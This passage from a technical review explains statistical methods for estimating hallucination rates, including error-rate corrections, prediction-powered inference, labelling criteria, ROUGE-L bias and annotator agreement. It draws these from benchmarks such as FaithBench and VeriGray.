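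Mistakes of this size are easy to make. If the owner estimates specificity from 100 correct answers, the standard error is three percentage points, so the estimate will be off by more than that about a third of the time.

The detector's error rates may also differ between the answers used to measure them and the answers it later checks. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had 85% sensitivity and a false positive rate of about 13% on artificial mistakes. Using those rates to correct its result on authentic reviews would have reduced the reported rate from 23.4% to about 15%, but the true rate was 1.7%.

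### How many answers to label

To estimate its error rates, a detector's owner needs a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the detector have labelled. Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that accounts for chance variation in the calibration set as well as in the larger set of answers. Converted to the terms used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

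[r(1 − r)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m_H + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_C] / J²

Here r is the flag rate among n answers without human labels, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The calibration set contains m_H hallucinations and m_C correct answers. When π is small, (1 − π)² is close to 1 and π² is close to 0, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval on simulated data with 1,000 answers, 200 calibration examples, and a judge with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. An interval based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few accuracy levels where the judge's errors canceled out.

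A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the worked case, assuming the detector has judged 10,000 answers and people can label 200.

| Method | Labelled answers | Margin around 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 100 hallucinated, 100 correct | ±8.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20 hallucinated, 180 correct | ±6.2 points |
| Human labels alone | Random sample of 200 | ±3.0 points |
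| PPI++, explained below | Random sample of 200 | ±2.7 points |

Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set, then choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to add. In this case, most of the labels should go to correct answers because they determine specificity. To reduce the margin to two points, the calibration set would need about 2,300 correct answers.

Using the 200 human labels alone gives a much smaller margin than either version of the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction would do better, assuming that the judge can label unlimited answers and the calibration set is large. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity beats human labels alone only if between 17% and 83% of answers are hallucinated. At a prevalence of 5%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 96%.

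Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons. Both tests concern preferences, so they don't show how often hallucination judges would meet the condition.

One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction when hallucinations are rare is that the calibration set can have a different prevalence from the answers under study, provided the detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. People can therefore label a set that is half hallucinated and apply the results to a model that rarely hallucinates. But finding 100 natural hallucinations at a prevalence of 5% would mean checking about 2,000 answers. Planting errors takes less work, but planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

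### Using the judge as a supplement

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. One version, PPI++, calculates

estimate = hallucination rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the unlabelled answers − flag rate in the labelled sample)

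Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the worked case and find 11 hallucinations, a rate of 5.5%. The detector flags 15% of this sample but 13.5% of the other answers, which suggests that hallucinations are slightly more common in the sample than in the rest. The best value of λ is about 0.28, so the estimate becomes 5.5 + 0.28 × (13.5 − 15), or 5.1%.

The value of λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. In the worked example, the detector's verdicts on thousands of extra answers reduce the margin only from 3.0 to 2.7 points.

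Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that even the basic form of prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on people's choices between responses from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for how often people preferred Claude averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true figure about as often as they should.

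These judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Because the Rogan-Gladen variance contains 1/J², halving J at least doubles the width of the interval. In simulations with a J of 0.2, Chen, Lu and colleagues found that the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

PPI++ needs a new random sample of labelled answers for each model under study. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, it's tempting to measure a judge once and use the same error rates for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of the difference:

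| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a less accurate result than the raw verdicts, and its entire interval put the wrong model ahead. Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so error rates measured on one model didn't apply to the other. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated the difference. On mathematics, where J was 0.40 and 0.52, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the two models were almost equal.

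Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and checking whether J differs between the models. If J is low or differs substantially, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable answer.

### Corrected rates below zero

The Rogan-Gladen correction can return a negative rate, which is impossible. In Ravikumar's study, a judge using Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether each recommended title was in the catalogue and flagged 0.6% to 2.7% of the film recommendations as hallucinated. When Ravikumar corrected these four rates using human labels, three fell below zero.

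The published figures suggest that the corrected hallucination rates were negative because of the judge's estimated false positive rate, although Ravikumar attributes the problem to having only three films in the labelled sample that were missing from the catalogue. The figures imply that the sample also contained 40 films that were in the catalogue and that the judge wrongly rejected one of them, which gives a false positive rate of 2.5%. Three of the models had reported hallucination rates of 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%, so subtracting 2.5% made all three negative. More examples of missing films would have improved the estimate of sensitivity, but the corrected rates would still have been below zero.

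One false alarm in 40 is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%. Lee and colleagues cut off their interval at zero, which removes the impossible values but doesn't make the estimate more precise. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result. The correction was more useful for toys, where hallucinations were common. It changed the range across the four models from 49–61% to 44–65%.

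### When a detector flags nothing

A reported rate of zero may mean there are no hallucinations, or that the detector can't report them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who reviewed the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. The defects the study describes include hallucinations, such as items the agent wrongly treated as being in the customer's basket, and other failures, such as ignoring a customer who confirmed an order.

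Because the check flagged nothing, the Rogan-Gladen numerator is zero minus the false positive rate, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. The formula can scale up a low flag rate, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a check that flags 10% of conversations and catches about a fifth of the defects. The true rate would then be between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and on whether specificity is 95%, 99% or 100%. They treat this as an illustration because they hadn't measured specificity, and their sensitivity figure counted recurring types of defect instead of conversations.

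In a set of 220 conversations, this system's LLM judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Neither these notes nor the judge's quality scores could affect the result, because the automatic check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The zero therefore reflected how the developers had built the check, and a better judge wouldn't have changed it.

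A count of zero flags can be informative if someone has measured the detector's sensitivity on similar answers. If a detector flags none of 100 randomly chosen answers, its true flag rate is probably below 3%. The hallucination rate would then be below about 4% if the detector's sensitivity is 80%, but could be as high as 59% if its sensitivity is 5%.

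## Are flagged answers wrong, or is the definition of an error wrong?

Often the flagged answer is right, and the flag comes from a definition of hallucination that doesn't suit the task. If a test's reference answer is "Paris", a judge that looks for unsupported claims will flag the response "Paris, which lies on the Seine", which is true, because the reference doesn't mention the Seine. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found that GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of correct answers when its prompt asked for unsupported claims and 15% when the prompt asked for false ones. It missed 1% of hallucinations with the first prompt and 12% with the second.

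### Two criteria and four answers

Many tests of hallucination detectors use questions with short reference answers. A model answers the questions, and a program or an LLM judge labels each answer by comparing it with the reference. Researchers then measure how well a detector's scores match those labels. The detector usually has no access to the reference.

Valjakka and colleagues define two criteria for the labels. In both, a is the answer, R is the reference, c is a single claim in the answer, and a label of 1 means hallucinated.

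faithfulness: y(a, R) = 1 if, for some claim c in a, R does not support c

factual correctness: y(a, R) = 1 if, for some claim c in a, R contradicts c, or c is a specific, checkable claim that is false

The table applies both to the question "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference.

| Answer | Content | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | Correct answer alone | 0 | 0 |
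| "Paris, founded in 1887." | Correct answer, false detail | 1 | 1 |
| "Lyon." | Wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | Correct answer, true detail | 1 | 0 |

The criteria disagree only on the true detail, because the reference neither supports nor contradicts a claim about the river.

A correct reference can't support a false claim, so any factually wrong answer is also unfaithful to the reference. A perfect faithfulness judge would therefore catch every factual error. Measured against factual correctness, its only mistakes would be false alarms, and its specificity would equal the share of correct answers that add nothing to the reference. If 60% of correct answers included a true detail missing from the reference, the judge's specificity would be 40%, even though all its faithfulness judgments were right.

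Other tests define errors differently. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a correct answer with a partly inaccurate detail as "no hallucination", and its annotators record the inaccurate words separately. "Paris, founded in 1887" would therefore pass. Researchers also disagree about refusals. Valjakka and colleagues count "I am not sure" as not hallucinated because it asserts nothing false, but some other tests count it as a hallucination.

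### Seven judges and 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues chose 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, which gave 900 answers.

One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking the reference first and then public sources such as Wikipedia if the reference didn't settle it. By these labels, 401 answers were hallucinated and 499 were not. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (Cohen's kappa = 0.808).

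Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers using different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or didn't support, and prohibited the use of outside knowledge. The factual prompt allowed details missing from the reference if they were true.

Of Llama-3-8B's answers, 134 were hallucinated and 166 were not. On these answers, switching from the faithfulness prompt to the factual prompt cut GPT-5.4's false alarms from 110 to 20, which lowered its false positive rate from 66% to 12%. Its misses rose from 1 to 13, so its sensitivity fell from 99% to 90%. The drop in false alarms was larger on Mistral-7B's answers, where GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers with the faithfulness prompt and 40 with the factual prompt.

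The table combines the published counts for all three answering models.

| Judge | Sensitivity: faithfulness prompt | Sensitivity: factual prompt | False positive rate: faithfulness prompt | False positive rate: factual prompt | Balanced accuracy: faithfulness prompt | Balanced accuracy: factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 88% | 76% | 15% | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 84% | 51% | 12% | 73% | 86% |
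| GPT-5-nano | 88% | 78% | 34% | 13% | 77% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 86% | 17% | 11% | 86% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 70% | 56% | 19% | 66% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 66% | 36% | 10% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% | 35% | 43% | 5% | 65% | 65% |

With the factual prompt, every judge raised fewer false alarms but missed more hallucinations. A likely reason for the extra misses is that factual correctness is harder to judge than faithfulness, because the judge has to determine whether a detail is true, not just whether it is in the reference.

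For most judges, the drop in false alarms outweighed the rise in missed hallucinations. GPT-5.4 raised 305 fewer false alarms across the 900 answers and missed 43 more hallucinations. Llama-3-8B did not improve overall, and its balanced accuracy stayed at 65%. On Mistral's answers, it raised only two false alarms with the factual prompt but missed 117 of 153 hallucinations. It had passed a short check with one simple example of each kind of answer, so it could apply the rule in easy cases, but it did not do so reliably on ordinary answers.

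Claude Opus 4.7's results changed little because it had rarely flagged true additions in the first place, but it isn't necessarily the better judge of faithfulness. The faithfulness prompt covered any unsupported claim, so many of GPT-5.4's flags may have been correct under that definition, and Claude may have applied a looser one. Finding out which model was more accurate would require human labels for faithfulness, which Valjakka and colleagues didn't collect. The contrast shows that two strong models can apply the same definition very differently.

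### Was it the definition or the wording?

The factual prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and phrased its rules as a series of questions. To separate the effect of length and phrasing from the effect of the error definition, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short factual prompt and a long faithfulness prompt, then gave all four versions to GPT-5-mini in a new run.

| Prompt | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
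|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, short | 97% | 53% |
| Faithfulness, long | 96% | 64% |
| Factual correctness, short | 83% | 12% |
| Factual correctness, long | 85% | 11% |

The definition of an error accounted for most of the difference. Changing it in the short prompt, while keeping the same format, cut the false positive rate by 41 percentage points. Adding detailed instructions to the factual prompt had little effect, but adding them to the faithfulness prompt made the judge flag more correct answers.

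Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether added details triggered the false alarms. They took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled as not hallucinated and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to the part that answered the question, without adding or changing any words. People then checked that each shortened version still gave the same answer, which left 138 pairs. For example, one original response named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, then described its plot and reputation. The shortened version kept only the title and the words needed to answer the question.

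The deletions reduced the average answer from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the original answers and 32 of the shortened ones, so its false positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Removing the extra material stopped 45 false alarms and introduced four. The remaining 32 flags must have other causes, unless some extra detail survived the deletions. This is possible because the people checking the pairs only confirmed that the main answer was intact.

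The size of these effects could differ in other settings, because the test used short references, English questions and three small answering models. A large model that makes fewer mistakes might add more true details, which would give a faithfulness judge more correct answers to flag. The human labels also contain errors. One person's labels served as the standard for all 900 answers, and the two annotators disagreed on about one answer in ten. GPT-5.4's verdicts with the factual prompt differed from that standard on 14% of answers, so some of its remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the labels.

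Longer answers also made agreement harder. The length limit cut off 258 of the answers. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 20% to 23% of these cut-off answers, but on only 4% to 5% of answers of at most 32 tokens. The factual prompt helped GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini on both complete and cut-off answers.

### Labels from entailment and word overlap

Older methods of labelling answers can't be given a new definition of an error in a prompt. Valjakka and colleagues tested one such method, an entailment checker with 11 billion parameters, on the same answers. At a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 395 of the 401 hallucinated answers and 468 of the 499 correct ones. False alarms made up at least 98% of its mistakes for each answering model, and its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

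The checker probably also flagged correct answers that added nothing beyond what the question asked, because it compared each answer with the reference without the question. A bare reference such as "Melbourne" doesn't imply that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, so the checker can flag even a minimal full-sentence answer. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01, the value that best matched the human labels, reduced the false positive rate to 37% and sensitivity to 70%. Entailment from the reference can't distinguish a true addition from a false one at any cut-off.

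ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers developed for summaries, compares words instead of meanings. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The common F1 version combines the share of the answer's words in that sequence with the share of the reference's words in it. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it once, the score is

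ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model's answer is "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The answer has 12 words, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15. Many researchers label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3 or 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, a correct answer longer than five words fails if the reference is one word.

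Wrong answers can score well. In another example, the question is how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has. The answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 because it shares one of its two words with the reference, "24 episodes".

ROUGE-L can err in either direction, depending on the threshold. Valjakka and colleagues chose the thresholds that best matched human labels on part of the data, then tested them on the rest. These thresholds were only about 0.03 to 0.07, low enough for most long but correct answers to pass. ROUGE-L flagged 13% of correct answers but caught only 51% of hallucinations, so about three-quarters of its errors were misses. At the more common threshold of 0.3, Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE-L labelled many correct answers as hallucinated.

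### How faulty labels change the ranking

Janiak and colleagues tested whether these labelling errors had made detectors look better than they were. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (questions people had typed into Google), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The researchers labelled every answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer's meaning with the reference. They then calculated each detector's AUROC with each set of labels.

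These results are for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open when the model saw no example answers. Length measures how long an answer is, and longer answers count as more suspicious.

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.934 | 0.634 | −0.300 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | −0.247 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | −0.204 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.268 |
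| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | −0.107 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | −0.073 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | −0.120 |

Semantic entropy rose from fourth with ROUGE labels to first with the judge's labels among the six detectors other than answer length. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's words were by its own probabilities, fell from third to fifth. Answer length beat all six detectors with ROUGE labels, which suggests that detectors were getting credit for finding long answers.

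The researchers report that perplexity's score dropped by 45.9%, but they divide the drop by the new, lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%, or 27 percentage points of AUROC. It is the largest drop among the six detectors. Across both models and all three question sets, 28 of the 36 scores fell and eight rose. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, for example, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

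Labelling errors don't always change a ranking. Suppose a share v of the answers labelled hallucinated really are hallucinated, and a share w of those labelled correct really are correct. If the errors have nothing to do with a detector's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (v + w − 1)

If v and w are both 90%, true AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.96 become 0.79 and 0.87. Both detectors look worse, but the better one still ranks first. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, labelling errors distort the ranking when they share a bias with a detector's scores, but not when they are unrelated to the scores.

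Answer length can bias both the detector and the label used to test it. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer answer tends to have a lower probability and is more likely to be flagged. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, also gives long answers low scores. The detector and the label then agree on long answers whether or not those answers are wrong. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling answers and found that using length alone as a detector was competitive with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when they came from an LLM judge.

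Janiak and colleagues showed the same effect by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition changes no facts, but after four repetitions the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Giving the models five examples of short answers brought the two sets of results closer together. For Llama, perplexity then had an average AUROC of 0.78 with both kinds of label.

The same problem can affect detectors that learn from labels. Chen and colleagues found that detectors performed significantly worse when errors in their training labels depended on the content of the example, as would happen if a labeller regularly rejected long answers.

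### How good are the replacement labels?

To check the judge's labels, Janiak and colleagues had three people assess 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The judge and ROUGE were equally sensitive, each flagging 95.7% of the hallucinations. But 73.6% of the judge's flags were right, compared with 40.1% of ROUGE's. The sample deliberately included cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the share of correct flags could be different on ordinary answers.

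Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers, and LLM judges again matched the human labels better than the usual word-overlap measures did. In tests covering 37 models, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* that automatic measures of hallucination often disagreed with human judgments.

If an LLM judge is also the detector being tested, it may make the same mistakes in both roles, which would make the detector look better than it is. The judge used by Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. When given example answers, Llama refused to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. Their test would count all of these refusals as hallucinations, but the factual criterion would not, so their results partly measure whether a detector recognizes refusals.

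A published AUROC is therefore specific to the labelling rule used to compute it. "Shifting Attention to Relevance", which introduced one of the scores tested earlier on biographies, labelled answers by word overlap or similarity of meaning to a reference. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a sentence-length answer meant the same as the expected one, but for biographies they labelled individual claims as true or false by hand. Results from these tests aren't directly comparable, even if they are all reported as "hallucination detection".

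### When faithfulness is the right test

Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to questions asked without a source document. For summaries and answers based on documents, they accept that faithfulness is often the right target. A summary should tell readers what a document contains, so an outside fact misleads them about the document even if it is true. Someone using a company's policy manual or a patient's records may also need to trace every statement to its source.

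The source is also much fuller in these tasks. A one-word reference omits nearly everything true about a subject, so a detail's absence from it is no sign of an error. If a summary includes a figure that the long report it summarizes doesn't mention, there is more reason to suspect the figure.

A rule that requires the document to support every sentence directly can be too strict. Chen and colleagues built a test called TRIVIA+, in which models answered questions using supplied documents that averaged about 9,300 characters. Annotators labelled each sentence "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" or "Supplementary". Both "Supported" and "Supplementary" sentences counted as faithful, so a sentence could pass without direct support from the document.

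*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) argues that even when a system searches for documents before answering, a true statement shouldn't count as a hallucination just because the documents don't contain it. The search may have returned incomplete, irrelevant or mistaken passages.

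Their detector, FRANQ, uses faithfulness as evidence about truth instead of as the final test:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

FRANQ uses an entailment model to estimate whether a claim is faithful, meaning that the documents support it. For longer answers, it estimates how likely the claim is to be true if faithful and if unfaithful from the probability the language model gives the claim with and without the documents. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being faithful, a 95% chance of being true if it is, and a 90% chance of being true if it isn't. FRANQ would calculate a 91% chance that the claim is true (0.19 + 0.72) and leave it unflagged, whereas a checker that tested only faithfulness would flag it.

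FRANQ's weakness is its estimate of whether unsupported claims are true, which depends on the model's own confidence. That confidence can be high for a false association or a memorized error. A faithfulness checker would catch such a claim because the documents don't support it. Where an unsupported statement is too risky even if it is probably true, its extra flags may be worth having.

Testing for truth also makes labelling harder, because the labeller needs evidence beyond the supplied documents. Fadeeva and colleagues first used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label the claims in their test set. About 90% of its "true" labels were right, but only about 40% of its "false" or "unverifiable" labels were. People therefore reviewed every claim in those two groups, which raised the overall accuracy of the labels for one model's answers from 78% to 91%.

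## Why are borderline cases hard for both people and detectors?

Borderline cases are hard because the definition of a hallucination leaves open how much a reader may infer from the source. Suppose an article says a train was 2 hours 45 minutes late, and a model summarizes this as "almost 3 hours". Careful annotators may disagree about whether the article supports the summary, and LLM judges disagree too. How researchers count borderline cases can change a judge's measured specificity from 87% to 72%, even when its verdicts stay the same.

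### Four labels instead of two

The train example comes from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test in which ten language models each summarized the same 75 passages. A hallucination here is a statement that the passage doesn't support, even if it is true. Annotators gave each doubtful part of a summary one of three labels. A summary with no labeled parts counted as "consistent".

| Label | Meaning | Source | Summary |
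|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The source supports it | Diversions were put in place | Diversions were set up |
| Benign | Not in the source, but true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept | President Biden visited Japan today | Joe Biden was in Japan today |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |
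| Unwanted | Contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither supported nor true | I ordered a pizza from downstairs | The pizza is yummy |

Annotators agree that the source lacks the detail in a benign addition, and the only doubt is whether the detail matters. But they disagree about whether the source supports a questionable phrase.

Each summary took the most severe label given to any of its parts. From least to most severe, the labels were consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted, so one doubtful phrase could make an otherwise accurate summary "questionable".

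The 11 annotators were graduate students and machine learning engineers. Most were experts in hallucination detection, and about half had published on it. At least two labelled each summary. Even so, in a trial run they struggled with passages that used European sports terms, so the researchers removed those passages.

### How far annotators agree

Raw agreement can make annotators look more consistent than they are. If two people each flag 10% of outputs at random, they will agree on 82% of them, mostly by both leaving an output unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

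κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of outputs on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha does the same for any number of annotators and starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

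Agreement on FaithBench depended on which labels the researchers compared.

| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

Some of the drop in the last row is inevitable, because "questionable" is a label for cases on which people are likely to differ.

Annotators first worked alone, and their agreement at that stage could be as low as 0. Discussing their disagreements then raised it considerably, although Bao and colleagues encouraged anyone who was confident to keep their label. Some of the early disagreement was oversight that discussion could correct, since even experienced annotators missed hallucinations that others had found. But discussion can't settle borderline questions, such as whether 2 hours 45 minutes is "almost 3 hours".

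Kappa also shows how well one person would score as a detector. Suppose two annotators flag the same share of outputs, and we treat one as the detector and the other's labels as correct. Then

sensitivity + specificity − 1 = κ

The left side is Youden's J, so balanced accuracy is (1 + κ) / 2. In TRIVIA+, the test of answers based on long documents, Chen and colleagues measured a multi-annotator kappa of 0.46 on cases with three independent votes. If about 35% of those answers were hallucinated, as in the whole set, one annotator scored against another would have a sensitivity of about 65% and a specificity of about 81%. A detector with those figures might be as good as a single human annotator. A majority of three votes is more reliable than one, so a good detector could score higher against the majority.

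Agreement can be much higher on simpler material. For example, kappa was 0.808 for the short factual answers in the study by Valjakka and colleagues.

### Testing on outputs that divide detectors

Bao and colleagues saw little value in labelling hallucinations that software already finds easily, so they chose passages whose summaries caused disagreement among five existing detectors: two entailment models from Google, the HHEM model mentioned earlier, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed those with noisy text.

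Detectors from 2024 and early 2025 did little better than chance on this set of summaries. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 62.3% when questionable summaries were counted as hallucinated and benign ones as correct. These figures are now out of date, and they don't apply to ordinary summaries.

Testing detectors on outputs they disagree about pushes their scores towards 50%. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on an output, exactly one is right. If a test contains only such outputs, the detectors' average accuracy is 50% on the hallucinated outputs and 50% on the correct ones, so their average balanced accuracy is also 50%, however accurate they are on other outputs.

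Suppose two detectors are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81% of outputs, both are wrong on 1%, and they disagree on 18%. On a test built from that 18%, each detector would score 50%, no better than guessing. The test would also leave out the 1% that both get wrong.

FaithBench is less extreme, because the five detectors could agree on up to three of the ten summaries of a passage, and the test also covers detectors that were not used in the selection. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the same detectors on FaithBench and on sets of summaries chosen in other ways. The table shows balanced accuracy.

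| Detector | Helped select FaithBench? | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | Yes | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| o3-mini as judge | No | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| MiniCheck 7B | No | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |

Tamber and colleagues warn that the detectors used to select FaithBench's summaries may do worse on it than they otherwise would. But MiniCheck's performance fell as much as GPT-4o's, even though MiniCheck wasn't used in the selection. Detectors seem to share weaknesses, so summaries on which five of them disagree are hard for others too.

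A case can be hard for detectors even when people agree about it. Disputed labels don't explain the drop, because this comparison left out the benign and questionable summaries. They also weren't the main source of error in the original test. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had accepted as consistent.

### Outside knowledge and double meanings

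Ding and colleagues object that the labels "benign" and "questionable" depend too much on the annotator's taste. For VeriGray, the test whose clear-cut sentences were used earlier to compare 15 detectors, they replaced both labels with categories based on why a sentence is unclear.

- A sentence is "out-dependent" if the document alone doesn't imply it, but the document and outside knowledge together do.
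- A sentence is "ambiguous" if it, or the document, has more than one reading and the readings lead to different labels.

The main example of an out-dependent sentence concerns the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the document, he received a green jacket in 1963, when he was younger than any previous wearer, and had six by 1986. A model wrote that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket and would call the sentence supported, but someone who doesn't follow golf would find no mention of six Masters wins in the document. To label a sentence out-dependent, annotators had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing fact.

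An ambiguous sentence described a chemical plant that moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The year could refer to the protests or to the move. The document dates only the protests to 2007, so the sentence is supported only on the first reading.

The researchers labelled 2,044 sentences, nearly all of which fell into these groups:

| Category | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Supported, explicitly or by implication | 74% |
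| Contradicted or fabricated | 15% |
| Out-dependent | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Under 1% |

Unclear sentences matter most for models that make few plain errors. In GPT-5's output, 6% of sentences were contradicted or fabricated, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. If annotators counted the second group as hallucinations too, the hallucination rate would rise from 6% to 22%. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, plain errors alone made up 32% of sentences.

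Ding and colleagues gave five LLM judges the full list of labels, and all five found only a small share of the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences. They usually labelled out-dependent sentences as supported. The researchers suspect that the judges fail to detect when they are relying on their own knowledge. A model that has learned about the Masters can fill the gap in the Nicklaus document without detecting it, which is an error only if the model's task is to check faithfulness. When GPT-5 was given relevant web pages, its "out-dependent" labels were correct more often, but it didn't find more of these sentences. The results for ambiguous sentences are rough because the test contains at most about 20 of them.

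Ding and colleagues also list four FaithBench labels that they consider wrong. In one case, the document identifies the year only as the 46th of the Booker Prize, and a model gave it as 2014. All the annotators called this consistent, although confirming it takes outside knowledge. In another, the document says that five holes-in-one by various players equalled a record, but a model attributed the record to one golfer's two holes-in-one. Although the model's claim is plainly wrong, one of the four annotators called it benign and two called it questionable.

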